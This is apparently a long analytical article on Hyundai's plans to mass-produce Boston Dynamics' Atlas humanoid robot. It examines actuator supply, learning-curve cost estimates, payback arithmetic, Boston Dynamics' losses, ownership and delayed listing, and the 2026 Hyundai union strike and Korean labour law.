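Hyundai can build factories quickly. It broke ground on the Metaplant in October 2022 and began making cars there two years later. If it started on the robot factory at the beginning of 2027 and kept the same pace, it would make its first robots in early 2029. The robot factory should take less time than a car plant because it doesn't need a paint shop or a press for body panels, and Hyundai could put it in an existing building. But Hyundai would still have to raise output gradually, as every new factory does. It could in theory have the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year by the end of 2028, but it is very unlikely to make that many during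 2028.

### Ten actuators for a robot with 56 joints

Hyundai Mobis will run a separate American factory for actuators. The Investor reports an annual capacity of 350,000 from 2028, while heise online reports about 300,000. That would be enough for 10 to 12 actuators in each of 30,000 robots. The Investor cites an industry estimate of more than ten per Atlas, and The Asia Business Daily reports about ten.

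Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom. If each has its own actuator, building 30,000 robots a year would take 1.68 million actuators. That is almost five times the larger capacity figure of 350,000, which would be enough for 6,250 robots.

Part of the gap may come from the hands. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Mobis Co-Develops Atlas Technology* summarises a June report by Meritz Securities analyst Junseong Kim, who treats body and hand actuators separately and expects Mobis to receive the technology for the hands as well. The hand actuators are small, and the 350,000 may not include them. Atlas's earlier grippers had seven actuators each, so if the specification includes the hand actuators, leaving them out would reduce the count from 56 to 42, which is still about four times as many as ten.

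A humanoid body could hardly work with only ten actuators, even if some joints share a motor or the number of movements in the specification does not match the number of actuators. Two legs with six joints each and two arms with seven each need 26, not counting the waist and neck. If each body needs 30, Mobis could equip fewer than 12,000 robots a year.

Two other explanations seem more likely. The 350,000 may be only the first stage of the factory, with more capacity to follow as Hyundai orders more robots, or Mobis may also make actuators in South Korea. The figure of ten actuators per Atlas quite possibly came from dividing 350,000 by 30,000, not from a count. Sales to other companies, a possibility that heise online raises, would make the shortage worse. Unless Hyundai announces more capacity, the actuator factory limits the plan to between a fifth and two-fifths of 30,000 Atlas robots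 a year.

The supply of actuators is also at an early stage. *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다* (함, 2026) reports that Mobis planned to begin making prototypes of the Atlas actuators in November 2026 at its research centre in Uiwang, near Seoul. Mobis has a confirmed order and expects to deliver from 2028, after testing performance and reliability with Boston Dynamics. It will double the staff of its robotics division, which it created only in July 2025, according to *현대모비스, 3분기 영업익 전년비 17.2%↑…"내달 아틀라스 부품 생산* (최, 2026).

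This leaves little time to find out how long the actuators last. A robot that moves one part a minute for two shifts a day handles 240,000 parts in a year. Its shoulders and elbows move out and back for nearly every part, which adds up to about 1.2 million cycles over five years. Engineers can run a joint faster on a test stand, but they cannot easily reproduce the dust, knocks and awkward loads of a factory. The robots now at RMAC presumably contain actuators that predate the Mobis production line, so their record will be only partly relevant to the robots of 2028.

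The rest of the supply chain looks easier. 이 (2026), in *아틀라스 관절 현대모비스, 심장은 삼성SDI·LG엔솔*, reports that Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution will supply the batteries, and that Mobis and three smaller Korean companies will supply the cameras. With one spare battery for each robot, 30,000 robots need 60,000 packs a year, which is a small order for companies that make electric-car batteries. If one camera maker falls behind, the others can cover for it, but Hyundai depends on Mobis alone for actuators. According to 권 (2026), in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, the group wants its key parts ready for mass production in 2027, so any serious fault found in the Uiwang prototypes would quickly threaten the 2028 date.

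### From $135,000 to $30,000 a robot

The Investor reports industry estimates that an Atlas will cost between $130,000 and $140,000 to make early in mass production, and about $30,000 once the total produced passes 50,000. The Asia Business Daily gives nearly the same numbers without naming a source. These estimates do not show what a customer would pay.

Such forecasts usually rest on a learning curve. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Workers become faster, engineers simplify the parts, and larger orders justify better machines. If C₀ is the cost of a unit at the start, r is the fall with each doubling, and d is the number of doublings since then, the cost is

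C = C₀ × (1 − r)^d

The required rate of cost reduction depends on how many robots have been built when an Atlas costs $135,000, which is hard to know. If the 1,000th robot costs that much, cumulative production doubles 5.6 times by the 50,000th, and the cost has to fall by about 23 percent each time to reach $30,000. If the 100th robot already costs $135,000, production doubles nine times and a 15 percent fall each time is enough.

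The later starting point seems more realistic. Mass production is due to begin in 2028, and at one robot a day Boston Dynamics would have made several hundred by then. If it reaches one an hour in 2027, it could have made more than 2,000, and the fall would have to be even steeper.

Wright found about 20 percent for aircraft labour. Ford's Model T car became cheaper by around 15 percent with each doubling, and solar panels and lithium-ion batteries by around 20 percent over several decades. So 15 percent would be ordinary, while 23 percent would put Atlas among the better cases. The following costs assume that the 1,000th robot costs $135,000:

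| Fall per doubling | 10,000th robot | 25,000th robot | 50,000th robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95,000 | $83,000 | $74,000 |
| 15% | $79,000 | $63,000 | $54,000 |
| 20% | $64,000 | $48,000 | $38,000 |
| 23% | $56,000 | $39,000 | $30,000 |

Most of the saving comes early. At the steepest rate, the 25,000th robot costs $39,000, so Hyundai would get a large part of the benefit even if it bought only as many robots as it promised in May. But every robot before the 50,000th costs more than $30,000. The robots from the 1,000th to the 50,000th cost about $45,000 each on average, and about $2.2 billion in total.

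There are good reasons to expect the cost to fall fast. Machining parts from solid metal, as the Waltham workshop does, costs far more per part than casting or pressing them by the thousand. The product version has fewer unique parts than its predecessor, and Boston Dynamics designed every component to suit car-industry suppliers. 함 reports that Mobis also hopes to sell its robot parts to other makers of humanoids, which would spread the cost of its machines over more actuators.

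The actuators are the main reason for doubt. Ham estimates that they account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and McMaster told Estrada that the share in Atlas is roughly 70 percent. They contain copper, bearings, precision gears and usually strong magnets. Practice makes assembly cheaper, but it doesn't lower the price of the copper.

Financial News' *30,000 Atlas Units Would Mean 1.4 Trillion Won* (2026) allows a rough check of the $30,000 cost target for the whole robot. If the sum in its headline is what Mobis would earn from actuators for 30,000 robots, each robot's set would cost about 47 million won, or $31,000 to $33,000 at 2026 exchange rates. The actuators alone would then exceed the target. If they make up 60 to 70 percent of the parts cost, all the parts together would cost between $44,000 and $54,000 before assembly. The headline figure may assume early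 prices, which would fall later. Still, it fits a learning rate of 15 to 20 percent better than one of 23 percent.

McMaster also said that Mobis will make the actuators "at cost", meaning without a profit. This would help Boston Dynamics but is hard to reconcile with investors' hopes for Mobis. Kim, the Meritz analyst, values Mobis's humanoid actuator business at 24.9 trillion won, or roughly $17 billion, and a business that never earned a profit would not be worth that. Either Mobis will charge other customers much more, or the arrangement will not last. If it ends, Atlas's actuators would become more expensive just as Boston Dynamics tried to make the robot cheaper.

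The company's history gives little support for a rapid fall in prices. Spot went on sale in 2020 for $74,500, and McMaster now puts the basic version at about $100,000, which is hardly a change after inflation. Production costs may have fallen anyway, with Boston Dynamics keeping the savings or using them to improve the robot. Spot has also sold in the low thousands at most, so it never reached the volume on which the forecast for Atlas depends.

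The date of the 50,000th robot also depends on annual production. If Boston Dynamics makes 2,000 robots in 2027, 5,000 in 2028, 15,000 in 2029 and 30,000 in 2030, which is an optimistic assumption, the total passes 50,000 near the end of 2030. If the supply of actuators limits production to 12,000 a year from 2028, the total reaches 50,000 at the end of 2031 or shortly afterwards.

### How soon a robot would pay for itself

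Boston Dynamics told The Decoder in January that most customers should recover their investment in Atlas within two years. The company has not published the calculation behind this, but a simple version needs only five numbers:

T = C / (w × s × v − m)

Here T is the payback time in years, C is the cost of the robot, and w is the yearly cost of one worker, including benefits. The robot works s shifts a day, and v is its useful output compared with a person's. The yearly cost of upkeep, including spare parts, software and human help, is m.

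As a base case, take a robot that costs $135,000 and works two shifts at half a person's speed. A worker costs $70,000 a year, a reasonable assumption for a car plant in Georgia, and upkeep costs $25,000. The robot then does $70,000 worth of work a year, saves $45,000 after upkeep and pays for itself in three years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the base case | Yearly saving | Payback |
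|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | 3.0 years |
| 80% of a person's speed | $87,000 | 1.6 years |
| 30% of a person's speed | $17,000 | 7.9 years |
| One shift | $10,000 | 13.5 years |
| Three shifts | $80,000 | 1.7 years |
| Worker costs $55,000 | $30,000 | 4.5 years |
| Worker costs $85,000 | $60,000 | 2.3 years |
| Upkeep of $15,000 | $55,000 | 2.5 years |
| Upkeep of $40,000 | $30,000 | 4.5 years |
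| Robot costs $54,000 | $45,000 | 1.2 years |
| Robot costs $30,000 | $45,000 | 8 months |

Speed is the most important assumption in the formula because nobody outside the companies knows how fast Atlas works, whereas Hyundai knows its own wages and shifts. The formula multiplies the three together, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect. To meet the two-year claim at a cost of $135,000, Atlas would need to work at about 66 percent of a person's speed, or faster if Boston Dynamics wants a profit on the sale. At a cost of $30,000, it would need to work at only 29 percent.

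A cheap robot can therefore be slow and still make money, but not if it works at less than 18 percent of a person's speed. Below that, the work is worth less than the upkeep, so Atlas would lose money even if Hyundai got it for nothing.

The upkeep figure depends heavily on how often a person has to step in. If one person can look after 24 robots, as in the earlier estimate for 99 percent success at parts sequencing, that help costs about $5,800 a year per robot over two shifts, which the $25,000 for upkeep can cover. At 90 percent success, one person could look after only two robots, and the help would cost $70,000 a year per robot. That is as much as the robot's work is worth, so cheaper actuators could not make up for it.

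The calculation leaves out installation, interest and changes to the building, all of which lengthen the payback period. It also assumes the plant has enough suitable work to fill both shifts. That is easier for the first hundred robots than for the 25,000th, since Hyundai will naturally start with the stations where Atlas saves the most. Later robots will be cheaper, but the jobs left for them will probably be harder, and the robots may work more slowly.

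## Losses, ownership and the delayed stock listing

Boston Dynamics has lost money in every year under Hyundai, and its annual loss more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. The company is unlisted, but Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company and a shareholder, reports Boston Dynamics' results in its own filings. Daum's *Inside Hyundai’s calculated silence on Boston Dynamics* takes the losses for 2022 to 2024 from those filings. *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) gives a 2025 loss of 528.4 billion won, or about $390 million, and a five-year total of 1,755.8 billion won.

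| Year | Net loss (billion won) | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 197 | |
| 2022 | 255.1 | about 29% |
| 2023 | 334.8 | 31% |
| 2024 | 440.5 | 32% |
| 2025 | 528.4 | 20% |

The 2021 figure is the total minus the figures for the other four years. It is less certain than the rest because Reuters puts the total at "nearly 1.7 trillion won".

Invezz's *Hyundai nears full control of Boston Dynamics in 325m SoftBank deal* (2026) puts Boston Dynamics' total revenue from the start of 2022 to September 2025 at 390.7 billion won, an average of 104 billion won (about $77 million) a year. Over the same period the company lost roughly 1.4 trillion won, more than three and a half times its revenue. Newsway reports that sales are rising.

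Hyundai Glovis invested 63.1 billion won in Boston Dynamics in the first half of 2026, according to *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Byun, 2026). If the other Hyundai shareholders paid in proportion to their holdings and SoftBank paid nothing, together they put in about 500 billion won in six months, nearly as much as the company lost in all of 2025. Some of that money may be for new buildings and machines, so the loss hasn't necessarily doubled again.

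The owners have funded nearly all of the five-year loss. iNews24's *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯* (2026) reports that Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, has invested about 800 billion won of his own money in Boston Dynamics. About 239 billion of that bought his original shares and 120 billion was for part of SoftBank's stake, which leaves some 440 billion for new shares issued to raise cash. Chung holds a quarter of the shares outside SoftBank's stake. If the other holders of those shares bought new ones in proportion, the owners have put in about 1.8 trillion won, almost exactly the amount of the loss.

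### What Spot and Stretch bring in

Until 2026 the revenue came mostly from Spot, Stretch and related services. Selling about 400 robots a year at $100,000 each, the price of a basic Spot, would bring in $40 million, or about half of the average yearly revenue. The rest presumably came from better-equipped Spots, the larger Stretch, software, maintenance and research work. The estimate is rough because early customers paid less for a Spot.

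Sales of Spot and Stretch show that Boston Dynamics can win customers outside the group. DHL, GlobalFoundries and the crew at Fukushima chose its machines without having corporate ties to it. The best evidence is DHL's commitment to more than 1,000 additional robots, because DHL had already seen how the machines perform in its own buildings. That commitment equals about half the Spot and Stretch robots that Boston Dynamics says it has deployed.

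Sales of such robots also grow slowly. Spot has been on the market for six years, yet Boston Dynamics' average revenue is still less than a fifth of its 2025 loss. The company may earn a profit on each Spot and still lose money overall if it spends more than that profit on developing new robots, and Atlas is expensive to develop. But even if Spot and Stretch had cost nothing to build, Boston Dynamics would have needed four to five times its actual revenue to break even.

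### SoftBank sells its last shares

When SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai in 2021, it kept 20 percent of the company. *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목* (양, 2026) explains that under the contract, if Boston Dynamics did not go public within a set period, SoftBank would have a put option, the right to sell its remaining shares to Hyundai on agreed terms, and Hyundai would have a call option, the right to buy them. Daum reports that Hyundai had promised to pursue a listing within four years, and that period ended in June 2025 without one.

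By then SoftBank's stake in the company was shrinking because the Hyundai shareholders were buying new shares and SoftBank largely was not. Its stake had fallen to 9.65 percent by the summer of 2026. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) reports that SoftBank's right to sell was due to expire on 20 July. On 16 July, Hyundai announced that SoftBank had used that right.

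Neither company published the price. The usual figure of $325 million comes from a South Korean newspaper, the *Maeil Business Newspaper*, which Reuters' *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million* cited in June. Other reports put it at about 500 billion won. If 9.65 percent of the company costs $325 million, the whole of it is worth

$325 million / 0.0965 = $3.37 billion

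The deal closed between July and September 2026 and became public on 17 November, when Hyundai Glovis filed its third-quarter report. Byun, citing the filing, reports that the shareholders had exercised all the options and that Glovis paid 46.5 billion won for another 1.08 percent. That price implies a value of 4.3 trillion won ($3.2 billion) for the whole company, a little less than press reports had suggested.

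Either figure is about three times the $1.1 billion valuation at which Hyundai bought control, but much of the increase is money the owners put in. SoftBank's return is a better measure. Its 20 percent stake was worth $220 million in 2021, and it sold its remaining stake for about $325 million. If it added no money after 2021, it gained 48 percent in five years, or about 8 percent a year. That is a respectable return on a loss-making company, but less than investors expect from a leader in humanoid robots.

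### Five trillion won or a hundred

Analysts' estimates are far higher. The table converts won to dollars at the September 2026 exchange rate, except in the first two rows, which use the reports' dollar figures.

| Basis | Whole company (trillion won) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Glovis's payment, from its filing | 4.3 | $3.2 billion |
| Reported price of SoftBank's stake | about 5 | $3.4 billion |
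| Market estimate in July 2026 | 30 | $22 billion |
| Range cited by Samsung Securities | 50 to 100 | $37 to $74 billion |
| KB Securities, for 2035 | 128 | $95 billion |
| IBK Securities, for 2030 | 141 | $105 billion |

An option price may differ from the market value. On a stock exchange, many buyers compete for the shares and the price changes with the news, but SoftBank had one buyer, a deadline, and terms it had agreed years earlier. If it let the deadline pass, it might be left with a small stake in a company that somebody else controlled and that had no listing date. A seller in that position may reasonably accept much less than the shares would fetch in an open market. According to 양, SoftBank was selling holdings in other fields to concentrate on OpenAI, so it had another use for the money.

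Still, the sale casts doubt on the higher estimates. At a valuation of 30 trillion won, SoftBank's shares would have been worth about 2.9 trillion won, nearly six times what it reportedly received. Yang and Kim report in *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full* that Hyundai could use its option to buy from 21 July, one day after SoftBank's option expired, and at a higher price. If Boston Dynamics had clearly been worth 30 trillion won, Hyundai would have had strong reason to use that option, and SoftBank could have earned more by waiting. SoftBank evidently doubted that Hyundai would pay the higher price, or did not want to take the risk.

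Hyundai Motor's shares hardly moved on the announcement. Shin Yoonchul, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, interpreted this in much the same way, telling Yang and Kim that investors seemed to be questioning the earlier valuations of Boston Dynamics rather than thinking Hyundai had found a bargain.

The highest estimate also depends on very demanding assumptions. 송 reports that IBK expects Boston Dynamics to sell 65,000 robots in 2030 and take in 10.9 trillion won. That revenue is about a hundred times the company's recent average, and the unit sales are more than twice the planned capacity of 30,000 robots a year, which Chung said in April would be in place by 2030, not 2028. The forecast works out at 167 million won (about $124,000) per robot, although it includes Spot and Stretch and probably some income from services. The 50,000 robots that McMaster mentioned for Hyundai are fewer than IBK's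 forecast for 2030 alone.

The estimates are less contradictory if they reflect different chances of success. Suppose Boston Dynamics is worth IBK's 141 trillion won in 2030 if everything works and nothing otherwise, and investors want a 20 percent annual return for the risk. Success would then be worth about 68 trillion won today. A price of 5 trillion won implies a 7 percent chance of success, and 30 trillion implies 44 percent. Outcomes between these extremes are also possible, but the two probabilities show roughly how far apart SoftBank and the optimistic analysts are.

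### Chung's quarter of the company

Hyundai companies and Chung have owned all of Boston Dynamics since the buyout. The largest stake belongs to HMG Global, an investment company owned by Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis. Hyundai Motor and Mobis held their shares directly until they moved them into HMG Global in 2022, according to Bizhankook.

| Owner | June 2021 | Before the buyout | After the buyout |
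|---|---|---|---|
| HMG Global (until 2022, Hyundai Motor and Mobis directly) | 50% | 56.4% | about 62.5% |
| Chung Euisun | 20% | 22.6% | about 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 10% | 11.25% | 12.47% |
| SoftBank | 20% | 9.65% | 0% |

Only Glovis's final share comes from a filing. The other two figures in the last column come from the plan that Lee reported in July, under which the owners would divide SoftBank's shares in proportion to their existing stakes. Glovis's final share almost exactly matches that plan, so Chung's 25 percent is very likely right.

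Chung's stake matters because he leads the group without having secure control of it. Hyundai Mobis is the largest shareholder of Hyundai Motor, which is the largest shareholder of Kia, which is the largest shareholder of Mobis. Anyone who controls Mobis can therefore largely control the rest, but Chung has long owned less than 1 percent of Mobis. His father, Chung Mong-koo, owns about 7 percent, and South Korean inheritance tax can take more than half of such a holding. To secure control, Chung would need several trillion won to buy Mobis shares and pay the tax.

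A listing could provide it. At the price SoftBank received, Chung's quarter of Boston Dynamics is worth a little over 1 trillion won. If the company were valued at 30 trillion won, his stake would be worth 7.5 trillion, and at a valuation of 100 trillion it would be worth 25 trillion. A listing would also let him sell shares gradually or borrow against them, which is difficult with unlisted shares. In *현대차 미래 퍼즐 '보스턴다이내믹스'···100% 베팅 의미*, 권 (2026) interprets full ownership partly as groundwork for Chung's long-term control of the group. Hyundai hasn't said so, and Chung may never sell, but the incentive is large.

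It also creates a conflict of interest. Chung runs the group whose car companies will buy Atlas, and he owns a much larger share of the seller than of the buyers. A high price for the robots would move money from Hyundai Motor's and Kia's shareholders to the owners of Boston Dynamics. The actuators raise the same problem. If Mobis makes them without a profit, as McMaster said it would, about 25 of every 100 won it gives up will benefit Chung personally, and only about 12 will return to Mobis through HMG Global. Mobis's other shareholders have good reason to ask about the terms. The arrangement may still make business sense, since a cheaper Atlas could sell in larger numbers and give Mobis more work later.

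South Korean governance groups objected to Chung's investment from the start. HuffPost Korea's *정의선의 보스턴다이나믹스 지분 추가 인수 가능성 놓고 한국기업거버넌스포럼·경제개혁연대 비판* (2026) reports that Solidarity for Economic Reform, a shareholder-rights group, has argued since December 2020 that Chung took a business opportunity that belonged to the Hyundai companies. In June 2026 it called on him to leave SoftBank's shares to those companies. The Korean Corporate Governance Forum warned in July that a further purchase by Chung could raise questions under the revised Commercial Act, which forbids directors from using a company's opportunities for themselves.

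In Chung's defence, he has put hundreds of billions of won into a company that has never made an annual profit under Hyundai, and he has paid for his share of every loss. Otherwise, the affiliates would have had to provide that money. The strength of the objection depends largely on what Boston Dynamics is worth. If SoftBank's price was fair, Chung paid 120 billion won in July's plan for shares worth about that much. If the company is worth 30 trillion won, the same shares are worth about 720 billion, and the affiliates gave up most of a 600 billion won gain. Hyundai can't easily argue both that the company is a great bargain and that its listed companies lost nothing by sharing it with their chair.

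### Why the listing has slipped

Lee reported in July that investors expected Boston Dynamics to list in about 2028, and some hoped for 2027. According to iNews24, Hana Securities analyst Song Sun-jae thought Hyundai might choose banks in the second half of 2026 to manage the listing. 이데일리's *BD, 소뱅 '풋옵션' 시한 임박…현대차그룹, '외부 투자' 가능성 솔솔* (2026) had suggested that Hyundai would bring in outside investors first. Their investment would have shown what buyers under no obligation would pay for Boston Dynamics, but Hyundai and Chung bought the whole company instead.

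On 14 September 2026, Reuters reported that a senior Hyundai executive with direct knowledge of the matter thought a listing in 2027 was unlikely (KSL, *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, 2026). Boston Dynamics had not yet put Atlas to work in large numbers and was still unprofitable. Junseong Kim, the Meritz analyst, expected a listing in 2029 or 2030, because Hyundai had to collect a lot of operating data and improve the robots before selling them widely to others.

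Hyundai denies that the listing has been delayed. An official told 송 that the group had never set a date, and Kia's chief executive had earlier told investors that it had not decided on outside funding either. This account is accurate for the past year or so, but it omits the four-year pledge that lapsed in 2025. SoftBank's exit suggested a delay even before the Reuters report because, as Nam notes, SoftBank would probably have kept its shares if it had expected a listing soon.

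Waiting makes some sense, because a 2027 listing would require Boston Dynamics to publish regular accounts showing heavy losses and hardly any sales of Atlas, a year before the robot's first regular job. By 2030 it could show investors how well or badly the robots had performed at the Metaplant. If losses stay at the 2025 level, the present owners will have to find another 2.1 trillion won for 2026 to 2029, on top of the cost of the factories. The group can afford that, since Hyundai Motor alone made a net profit of about 13 trillion won in 2024. It also no longer has an outside shareholder to consider, which Byun's industry sources expect to speed up decisions.

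### Sales within the family

Because the listing was postponed, Prasad does not have to prepare a loss-making company for the stock market in the first year and can spend more time making Atlas reliable. But a chief executive without outside shareholders also gets less outside criticism, and the owners who judge the results are largely the companies that will buy the robots.

Those purchases could transform Boston Dynamics' accounts, but they would not show whether anyone else wants Atlas. If the group bought 5,000 robots a year at the early cost estimate of $135,000 each, Boston Dynamics would receive $675 million a year, nearly nine times its recent average revenue. The company would also benefit from higher output and lower unit costs. But Hyundai would in effect be agreeing the price with itself. A high price could make Boston Dynamics look profitable at the car plants' expense, and a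 low one could make Atlas look cheaper to use than it is.

An outside customer has no such reason to be generous. It can compare Atlas with a rival humanoid, a fixed robot arm or a human worker, and buy none if the cost isn't justified. A first order may be only an experiment paid for from a research budget, so a repeat order, like DHL's for Stretch, would be much better evidence that Atlas is worth buying.

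## Hyundai's workers and the dispute over robots

Hyundai's car plants are the first market for Atlas, and their workers may lose jobs to it. In South Korea these workers have a powerful union, the Hyundai Motor branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, with almost 40,000 members. On 22 January 2026, just over two weeks after the CES presentation, the union warned of "employment shocks". Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) quotes an internal letter in which the union told members that no robot would enter the workplace without an agreement with management.

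The union also argued that three workers, each paid 100 million won (about $72,000) a year, cost 300 million won, while a robot costs only its maintenance once the company has bought it, according to its statement in The Asia Business Daily (2026). Investors' enthusiasm for Atlas had just made Hyundai Motor the third most valuable listed company in South Korea, and the union said it did not know whether to laugh or cry.

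### From the warning to the strike

The year's wage talks would probably have been difficult even without Atlas. In December 2025 the members had elected Lee Jong-cheol to lead the branch. The Asia Business Daily's *4.5-Day Workweek and Progressive Severance Pay* describes him as a hardliner. The demands union delegates adopted on 16 April were mostly about money, including 30 percent of the previous year's net profit.

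The union wanted Hyundai's production workers to receive a fixed monthly salary instead of an hourly wage with extra for overtime and night shifts. Under the hourly system, workers' pay could fall if robots took over part of their work, even if no one lost a job. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026) interprets the demand as protection against automation.

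In early June the union asked for joint talks on job insecurity caused by AI. The company replied that it was too early to predict the effect on employment and that existing laws, including those on personal data and AI, already gave workers enough protection, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. This was a weak answer, because neither law guarantees anyone a job, and a few weeks earlier the group had told investors it would put more than 25,000 robots into its plants.

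The union broke off the talks on 12 June, and on 24 June its members voted to allow a strike. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that more than 86 percent voted in favor, while *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports 92 percent. The lower figure is probably the share of all members and the higher one the share of those who voted.

The union began two-hour stoppages on 13 July and held its first full-day strike in ten years on 21 August. Members stopped work 15 times for a total of 60 hours, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites industry sources who put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales. Hyundai and the union reached a deal on 25 August. It was approved by 61.55 percent of those who voted,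 or slightly less than half of all members.

| Union demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Base pay up 149,600 won a month | 100,000 won |
| 30% of net profit as a performance bonus | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus up from 750% to 800% | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| Fixed monthly salary | A joint study |
| Retirement age of up to 65 | Only if the law changes |
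| More hiring | 500 technical workers in 2027 and 2028 |
| Job guarantees related to AI | Information and joint discussion |

### A pay strike with robots in it

Hyundai's strikers wanted higher bonuses, later retirement and protection against AI and automation, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters report. Two other articles describe the strike less accurately. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presents it as a strike about Atlas. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* goes further, saying in its headline that the workers are striking to stop Boston Dynamics.

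Robots were probably not the main issue in the strike. 최 lists pay, the reinstatement of dismissed workers, retirement and bonuses as the points of conflict, but not robots. Management's last concessions were also largely about money. *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement* (Lee, 2026) reports that the final offer added 2,000 won to monthly base pay, 500,000 won to the lump sum and some smaller benefits. Members who had struck mainly to keep Atlas out would be unlikely to have returned to work for those terms.

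However, the issues of pay and robots were partly connected. Fixed salaries, later retirement and new hiring would all protect workers in a plant that needed fewer hours of human labour, although the union also had older reasons for wanting them. On 8 July Hyundai agreed to study the fixed salary, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). The union still set the dates of its first stoppages that day, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor union to stage two-hour partial strikes daily* (2026).

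The union got much less on robots than it had claimed in January. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects, and the two sides will discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses. The union also accepted that physical AI and robotics are essential to Hyundai's future. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security. Kia's union signed a separate and equally general agreement on job stability, according to iNews24's *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* (2026).

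### What the union can bargain over

South Korean unions can bargain over wages, hours and other working conditions. The courts traditionally treated a decision to buy new machinery as the employer's to make. A union could bargain over the transfers or lost pay that followed, but it could not normally strike against the purchase.

A revision of the labour law, known as the Yellow Envelope Act, took effect in March 2026 and widened the grounds for a strike to include business decisions that affect working conditions. Replacing people with robots seems an obvious example, but courts will probably have to decide whether a union can strike over the introduction of robots or only over its consequences. Before striking, the union must also go through state mediation and win the votes of more than half of all its members.

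Hyundai's collective agreement gives the union a stronger position than the law does. It requires the company to notify the union of plans for new machinery, and a joint committee must then approve the resulting transfers and retraining. The January claim that no robot could enter without an agreement rests largely on this clause. Management could answer that the clause covers what happens to the workers, not the decision to buy robots, but it is hard to put a robot at a workstation without moving the person who works there.

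The union has used this power more to negotiate terms than to block machines, and Hyundai's Korean plants have been full of robot arms for decades. In 2020 the union accepted One-Kit, a system that supplies the parts for each car as a set, although the system implied fewer jobs, according to Woo and Kim's *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* reports that the joint employment committee chose retraining as its main response to job losses in the same period. The January statement may therefore have been an opening bargaining position.

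The 2026 negotiations covered wages and a list of separate demands. The full collective agreement, including the clause on new machinery, comes up for renegotiation in 2027, a year before Atlas is due to start work.

Subcontracted workers have less protection. Atlas may affect them first because Korean carmakers often leave parts sequencing to outside firms. Under the revised law, a company that in practice controls the working conditions of a subcontractor's staff may have to bargain with them. In June Hyundai refused to bargain while the labour commission in Ulsan, where it has its largest plant, was still deciding whether it had to. The August deal includes terms on these workers' basic rights. In September Hyundai Steel, another group company, reached a first deal under the revised law with unions at four of its subsidiaries, according to *Hyundai Steel reaches first deal under revised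 labor law* (Ahn, 2026).

### Georgia has no such agreement

The Korean union's agreement does not apply in Georgia, where Hyundai will first use Atlas. The Metaplant there appears to have no union, like Hyundai's older plant in Alabama. An American employer has to bargain only if a majority of the workers have chosen a union, so Hyundai can bring in Atlas there without consulting its workers.

American unions still have some indirect influence. In 2023 the United Auto Workers won large pay rises at the three Detroit carmakers, and Hyundai then announced a 25 percent rise for its American factory workers, as Fortune (2023) reported. Higher pay makes a union less attractive to workers, but it also means that a robot that replaces them pays for itself sooner.

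Hyundai's deal with the state also gives the Metaplant's workers some protection. Hyundai promised about 8,100 jobs in return for about $1.8 billion in incentives, and it may have to repay part of that money if it falls well short. The Robot Report counted only about 1,500 employees at the plant, so Atlas is more likely to slow hiring than to cause dismissals in its first years there.

Hyundai had not decided by July whether to use humanoids in its Korean plants. The Korean union has reason to worry even if Hyundai never uses them there. If Atlas makes cars cheaper to build in Georgia, Hyundai could move production there from Ulsan, and a veto over robots in Ulsan would not prevent that.

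In *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, Chea (2026) argues that the union puts Hyundai at a disadvantage, since even companies with strong unions in Europe have met little resistance to humanoids. The main example, however, is a non-unionised BMW plant in South Carolina. Chea also quotes Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, who recommends getting the unions "on board" and cites Germany, where she considers them supportive.

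### Injuries, labour shortages and new jobs

At CES, Jaehoon Chang said that the robots would do dangerous and repetitive work that people don't want and would create new kinds of jobs. The safety argument has good support. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Rania Gihleb and colleagues compared American local labour markets with different exposure to robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers.

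The same areas also had more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems, perhaps because people lost jobs or feared losing them. In Germany, where workers have more protection, the researchers found less physical strain and disability without clear harm to mental health. The benefit for Hyundai's workers will depend on which jobs Atlas takes, and the announced timetable has it taking the heaviest ones last.

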